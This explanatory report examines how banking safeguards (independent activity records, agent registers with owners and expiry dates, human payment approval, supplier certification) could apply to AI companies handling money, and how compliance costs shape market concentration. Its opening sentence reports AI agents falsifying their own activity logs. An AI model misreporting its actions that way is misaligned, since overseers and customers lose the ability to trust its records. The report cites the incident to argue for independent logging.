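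The agents also falsified their own activity logs. Banks don't let traders settle their own trades, and Rosenbacke and colleagues apply the same principle to agents by saying that a separate system should record their actions. This matters for payments because a bank can't rely on an agent's own record of what the customer asked for.

They also propose a register that gives each agent a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions it needs, and an expiry date. A bill-paying agent that expired after a year would stop paying for a gym membership its owner had forgotten. They cite a vendor's survey in which 82 percent of organisations had found unapproved agents running.

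A bank's definition of an incident is harder to apply to an AI company. A missing $5,000 shows up at a bank because its accounts have to balance, but bad advice leaves no gap in an AI company's accounts, because the loss happens months later in court. Storing records for a long time is also riskier for a general chatbot, since users may have told it about an illness or a divorce in the same conversation. A company could limit this risk by keeping full records only when a user connects a bank account or reports an error.

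### Human approval of payments

Human approval is the easiest banking practice to copy for payments. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) says supervisors may require a person to approve high-impact financial decisions. A customer who must approve the payee and the amount will probably notice if an AI assistant tries to pay $5,000 instead of $500, and the bank gets a record of what the customer authorised.

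A bank typically has one employee prepare a large transfer and another release it, but a household has no second employee. A customer who gets 40 approval requests a month will soon approve them without reading them. An AI company could ask for approval only for new payees and payments above $100, which might reduce the 40 requests to five. A monthly cap of $300 on everything else would limit the damage if the agent went wrong.

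Bank model rules don't help firms choose those numbers. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) observes that existing frameworks cover what firms should monitor and document, but generally not how much authority to give an AI system as evidence about it accumulates. A sensible company would start with low limits and raise them as the agent built a track record.

Requiring users to approve an AI's output does little to protect them when the output is advice. People ask a chatbot about an old debt because they don't know the law, so they can't check the answer.

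### Consumer-protection law in 2026

AI companies may have to adopt some of these practices whether or not they take banks as a model. In October the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer-protection violations, as part of an investigation it began in the summer (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The demands run to 50 pages for each company and cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). On October 26 the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic has said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

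States are going further. On October 14, eight of them filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI under their consumer-protection laws (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice and coaches people to hurt themselves or others. OpenAI says it has already built in protections for children and that it wants industry-wide rules. The sums could be large, since Meta agreed in August to pay $18 billion to settle claims from nearly every state over children's use of social media. None of the reported claims against OpenAI concerns financial advice, but a state that can sue over bad medical advice could presumably use the same law to sue over bad advice about debt.

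On September 24, 26 attorneys general, from 24 states, the District of Columbia and American Samoa, asked Congress to regulate AI. Their letter is about AI development in general, and names the financial system as one of three things at risk, along with critical infrastructure and national security. Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026) lists what they want:

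- federal oversight of safety testing
- a government-led response to incidents, with public findings
- safety decisions by experienced leaders who are free from pressure to maximise profit
- international cooperation on the pace of AI development
- no federal law that overrides state laws, and full authority for states to enforce federal protections

The state attorneys general also don't want regulation to shield the leading AI companies from competition (Tyson (2026), in *26 state attorneys general call on Congress to rein in AI*). Their first three demands resemble requirements banks already face, but none is specific to loans, payments or financial advice.

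This pressure could lead AI companies to build their own compliance capacity. To answer a 50-page demand, a company must establish what incidents it had, who chose the safeguards and whether its advertisements were true. Bank examiners ask many of the same questions. Suppose an AI company already pays for half of a financial compliance department because of these demands. In the break-even model, its added cost for a bill-paying service falls from $5 million to $2.5 million a year, and it breaks even at 250,000 customers instead of 500,000. The bank still needs 50,000, so its advantage shrinks from tenfold to fivefold. The largest AI companies would benefit more from saving time than from saving money, because they would already have the logs, the complaints staff and lawyers who know how regulators work.

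An AI company won't get a licence, anti-money-laundering controls or years of data on lending outcomes from lawsuits. A bad settlement can also count against a later licence application, as Wise found. The new compliance capacity would therefore help most with advice, where AI companies face the fewest financial rules and their users have the least protection.

Leaders at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed an industry body to test advanced models before deployment, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). The idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which brokers fund and the SEC oversees. FINRA can examine brokers' dealings with customers and can fine or expel brokers. A body with those powers could give AI companies something like a bank's supervisory record.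 A body that only tested models before release would not find out about later dealings with customers, such as the person who paid $50 on an old debt.

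## What this means for market concentration

Compliance costs affect three markets differently, and a few firms can come to dominate any one of them while the other two stay competitive. In the first, banks and fintechs compete to sell accounts, loans and advice. In the second, apps and assistants compete to be the customer interface, the place where people go with questions about money. In the third, AI and cloud companies compete to supply firms in the first two. For example, someone with savings at a small local bank can ask ChatGPT which card to pay off and get a loan decision from a model that forty other lenders also use.

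### How concentrated each market is

| Market | Recent measure | Weakness of the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts, loans and advice (US) | JPMorgan holds a little over a tenth of deposits | Leaves out loans and advice |
| Customer interface | Over 200 million people a month ask ChatGPT about money; Erica has over 21 million active users | The companies count different things |
| Cloud and computing for British financial firms | The top three have 79% of reported relationships (2026) | Counts relationships, not spending |
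| AI models for British financial firms | The top three have 44% of reported relationships (2024) | Two years old |

More than 4,000 American banks compete with JPMorgan for deposits. Federal law generally stops a bank from buying another if the combined bank would hold more than 10 percent of the country's deposits. JPMorgan already exceeds that limit, so apart from rescuing failing banks, it has to grow by attracting customers.

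Concentration is harder to measure at the interface. The share of new accounts and loans that begin in each app or assistant would be more informative than the number of users.

Some of the best figures on supplier concentration come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run with the FCA. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded, and that the three largest cloud and computing providers had 79 percent of the relationships those firms reported. The top three's share was 73 percent in the survey's 2024 edition, though the two surveys covered different firms.

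Competition authorities often measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share and adding up the results. The American agencies' 2023 merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Three suppliers with 79 percent between them score at least:

3 × (79 ÷ 3)² ≈ 2,080

This assumes the three are equal in size and leaves out everyone else, so the true score is higher. JPMorgan's share adds only a little over 100 points to the score for American deposits. The comparison is rough because one figure is based on relationships and the other on dollars.

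Model suppliers were less concentrated in 2024, but the top three's share had risen to 44 percent, from 18 percent in 2022. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, highlights that rise in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025). In Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 76 percent of industry respondents used OpenAI's models, 57 percent Google's and 35 percent Anthropic's. These shares total 168 percent, so many firms must use more than one supplier.

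### How compliance costs affect each market

In the market for accounts and loans, compliance costs probably protect large banks from competition by mid-sized fintechs and burden small banks more than large ones. AI adds another fixed cost, because a bank has to review its AI supplier. If a review costs $30,000, a bank with 5,000 users pays $6 per user, and a bank with 5 million users pays less than a cent per user.

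AI use is already uneven among UK financial firms. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that ten firms accounted for 43 percent of all AI systems in the 2026 survey, while almost half of firms had ten systems or fewer. Large firms have more departments that can use AI, so this gap doesn't show that compliance costs held the other firms back.

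Compliance review may put banks at a disadvantage in serving customers, because it can delay a bank's assistant while people already use general chatbots. People who have spent two years asking ChatGPT about money may not switch when their bank's assistant arrives. In the British survey, 16 percent of firms that answered the detailed questions used AI agents for automated customer communications, and 34 percent either used them or planned to.

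Compliance costs can also lead firms to choose the same few AI suppliers. *Third Party Risk Management Observations and Recommendations for Federal Banking Agencies* (2026), by the Consumer Bankers Association and three other industry groups, describes how banks review a supplier's finances, security, incident reporting and legal compliance. Established suppliers have staff who answer the bank's questions, but newer ones often don't know what banks are required to ask. A bank employee with a deadline will therefore find it easier to approve an established supplier.

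Large suppliers don't necessarily pass a stricter test. According to the same paper, banks often can't get the information they want from dominant cloud and AI companies, and can't credibly threaten to switch suppliers. The paper asks regulators not to criticise banks for lacking information that they can't obtain commercially. That seems fair to a small bank, but it could let a dominant supplier withhold its test results and keep a contract that a startup would lose for doing the same. The paper gives the industry's view, and Anthropic and JPMorgan took part in the discussion behind it.

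Websites also favoured the biggest vendors when the GDPR took effect, though most of that preference faded within months. Banks may favour the biggest vendors for longer, because they have to repeat their reviews.

### Banks can win customers and still depend on suppliers

Suppose banks win the whole market for bill-paying assistants. Each customer brings in $10 a year, of which the bank pays $1 to its AI supplier. If the few suppliers that pass banks' reviews all raise their price to $4, a bank with 10 million customers pays $40 million a year instead of $10 million. That $30 million increase is more than six times the $4.5 million a year that the bank's existing compliance department saved it, compared with a newcomer, in the break-even model. A startup that licensed the same AI model would pay the higher price too, but an AI company with its own model would not.

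Compliance also makes it harder to escape such an increase, because a bank must review and validate a new supplier before switching. If that costs $300,000, a supplier could charge a bank with 200,000 customers up to $1.50 more per customer each year than its rivals before the bank could recover the cost of switching within a year. For a bank with 10 million customers, the limit would be 3 cents. Small banks are therefore easier to overcharge, even without counting any discounts that large banks negotiate.

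The British survey suggests that firms increasingly depend on outside suppliers for the AI systems they rate highly material. Suppliers provided 39 percent of all reported systems, but their share of highly material ones was 53 percent, up from 35 percent in 2024. Only 24 percent of respondents had deep knowledge of suppliers' systems, compared with 77 percent for systems built in-house. Wraight reports that 81 percent relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts instead.

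techUK, a technology trade body, argues that British finance doesn't need to own its technology as long as it keeps control and choice. Choice can be narrower than it looks, however. The Financial Stability Board points out that the largest cloud companies increasingly sell AI models as well, and may price their services in ways that discourage customers from using anyone else's. A bank that buys models from two developers may also run both on the same cloud. Open-weight models, which a bank can download and run on its own computers, reduce this dependence, but the bank then needs engineers to run them.

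### The same mistake on the same day

Suppose 40 lenders use one supplier's model to read applicants' bank statements, and the supplier releases an update that causes the model to treat weekly pay as monthly pay. Someone who earns $1,000 a week now appears to earn $1,000 a month, and every lender turns them down. If each lender gets 500 applications a day and 30 percent come from people paid weekly, the error could affect up to 6,000 applications a day.

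When only one lender makes a mistake, the applicant can try another. Suppose every lender wrongly refuses 5 percent of good applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that three lenders in a row refuse the same person is:

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0125%, or 1 in 8,000

If all three lenders use the same model and it makes the same error each time, the chance that all three are wrong is 5 percent. Each lender is equally accurate whether or not they share a model, so a validator who tests only one lender's model would never see the difference.

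An error in the other direction would threaten the lenders themselves. If the update doubled applicants' apparent income, each lender might make 20 bad $10,000 loans a day. After 60 days, each would have lent $12 million to people who couldn't afford to repay it, for a total of $480 million across the 40 lenders. Losses on that scale could bankrupt a small bank, but a shared error would endanger the banking system only if it were much larger, went unnoticed for longer, or disrupted payments at many big banks at once.

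Official findings are similarly mixed. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board found little empirical evidence that AI was making firms behave more alike in markets in ways that affected outcomes, but it said regulators had no direct measure of this. Its survey drew 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Few respondents assessed which AI services were critical, and the board saw little sign that they looked closely at how easily firms could replace a supplier.

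The Bank of England sounded more worried a year later. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, says that advances in AI are deepening connections across the financial system through shared technologies and suppliers. Outside experts at a workshop recorded in the Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2025) had warned that similar models could make the same errors even if they came from different vendors. A backup supplier therefore protects a bank better against an outage than against an error that both suppliers' models make.

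For now, most British firms keep AI agents away from the riskiest tasks. According to DIGIT, no more than 9 percent of those that answered the detailed questions used agents to start payments, execute trades or approve outcomes for customers, or planned to within a year. But firms expect to depend more on suppliers. Forty percent rated critical dependencies on outside suppliers as a high or severe concern now, and 63 percent did so for the next one to three years.

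### Four remedies

| Remedy | How it works | Who bears the cost | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules scaled to size | Small firms face fewer or simpler requirements | Customers, if a small firm harms them and can't repay | A small firm can still harm many people |
| Shared certification | One assessor checks a supplier and many banks use the result | Undecided | One assessor's mistake spreads to every bank |
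| Oversight of critical suppliers | Regulators supervise suppliers directly | Undecided in Britain | Covers outages better than wrong answers |
| Data-access rights | Customers can make banks share their data | Banks, unless they can charge for it | May strengthen the largest AI assistants |

Scaling rules to bank size helps small banks most directly. Federal model guidance already focuses on banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and the OCC has moved to end some mandatory examination requirements for community banks. But a bank's assets don't reliably indicate how many people its AI systems can harm. A sponsor bank with $1 billion in assets might serve 5 million customers through fintech apps. Scaling the rules to the number of people a system affects and what it can do to them would make more sense. An agent that moves money would then face the same limits at every bank.

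Shared certification would help small banks in a different way, by giving a community bank without an AI expert a professional assessment to start from. *Banking Innovation Standards Development Organization* (2026), a draft dated July 21, proposes a voluntary body to set standards for banks' suppliers. Independent assessors would check each supplier against the standards, and a programme called RAMP would issue certificates and list them in a registry. The accounting firm Forvis Mazars (2026) says the plan is at an early stage and cites a Bloomberg Law report that the FDIC is working on it with trade associations.

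Under the draft, regulators would let a bank rely on a certificate when it takes on a supplier, and would not penalise the bank for that choice. The draft also says that a certificate is no safe harbour. Both can be true if regulators can still act against the bank for how it manages the supplier afterwards. Banks could keep using uncertified suppliers, but without the same protection from criticism, so a cautious bank would probably choose a certified one.

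Certification could hurt new suppliers because a certificate is a fixed cost. Suppose a supplier spends $20,000 answering each bank's questions, and a certificate would cut that to $4,000 per bank but cost $200,000 a year.

| Banks served | Cost of separate reviews | Cost with a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $100,000 | $220,000 |
| 50 | $1 million | $400,000 |
| 500 | $10 million | $2.2 million |

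With these figures, a certificate pays for itself only once a supplier serves 13 banks. The organisers haven't settled the real fees, and they could charge small suppliers less.

Repeated reviews also have some value. If ten banks each had a 20 percent chance of spotting a flaw, and their reviews were independent, the chance that at least one would spot it would be 89 percent. But banks often read the same supplier documents, so they would all miss any flaw those documents leave out. A single assessor who tests the system could do better, provided the certificate lapses when the supplier makes a major change to its model. The draft leaves the definition of a major change for later.

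Direct oversight puts some of the burden on the suppliers. Britain's rules for critical third parties took effect in January 2025, but they apply to a supplier only after the Treasury designates it. In April 2026 the chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee complained that the powers were "sitting unused", according to The Star's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). The Treasury designated Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle in July, as International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services* reports. It had designated nine suppliers in total by November 17, according to Wraight's *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026).

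Regulators want views by January 19, 2027 on how to recover the cost of this oversight (Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026)). If suppliers pay, they can pass the cost on to banks. Reuters' *UK to regulate cloud service providers Microsoft, Google and others* (2026) describes the aim of the rules as reducing the risk of cyberattacks and technology outages. The rules may therefore not cover a model that stays online and secure but gives 40 banks the same wrong answer about old debts.

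American regulators already have some power over suppliers under the Bank Service Company Act, which lets them examine companies that provide services to banks. The four industry groups note that regulators have few spare examiners and that it is unclear which suppliers the Act covers. They suggest that regulators let banks report suppliers that refuse reasonable questions, and use the reports to decide whom to examine. This could require few examinations, because the threat of one might be enough to make a supplier answer. It would also give small banks some of the bargaining power they lack.

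Data-access rights affect the first two markets by making it easier to leave a bank or use an outside assistant. They matter most to startups that can't negotiate with JPMorgan. But the rights that let a startup read someone's accounts also let OpenAI read them, and OpenAI has far more users. Banks could lose some of their hold on customers to one or two AI companies. To limit that, the law could also let people move their financial history and instructions from one assistant to another.

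### When easier entry weakens protection

Making it easier for new firms to enter a market weakens consumer protection if it removes a safeguard that prevents losses or helps customers recover their money. For example, a regulator that let small fintechs skip daily ledger checks would save them money but risk another failure like Synapse's.

Entry can become easier without weakening consumer protection. A supplier that answers one thorough questionnaire instead of fifty similar ones is no less safe, as long as someone competent reads the answers. British payment rules also let licensed newcomers compete without making customers work out which company was at fault for an unauthorised payment.

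Faster charter decisions are risky if the regulator needed the extra months to find problems like the ones in Bunq's application, but they do no harm if it spent those months waiting for paperwork.
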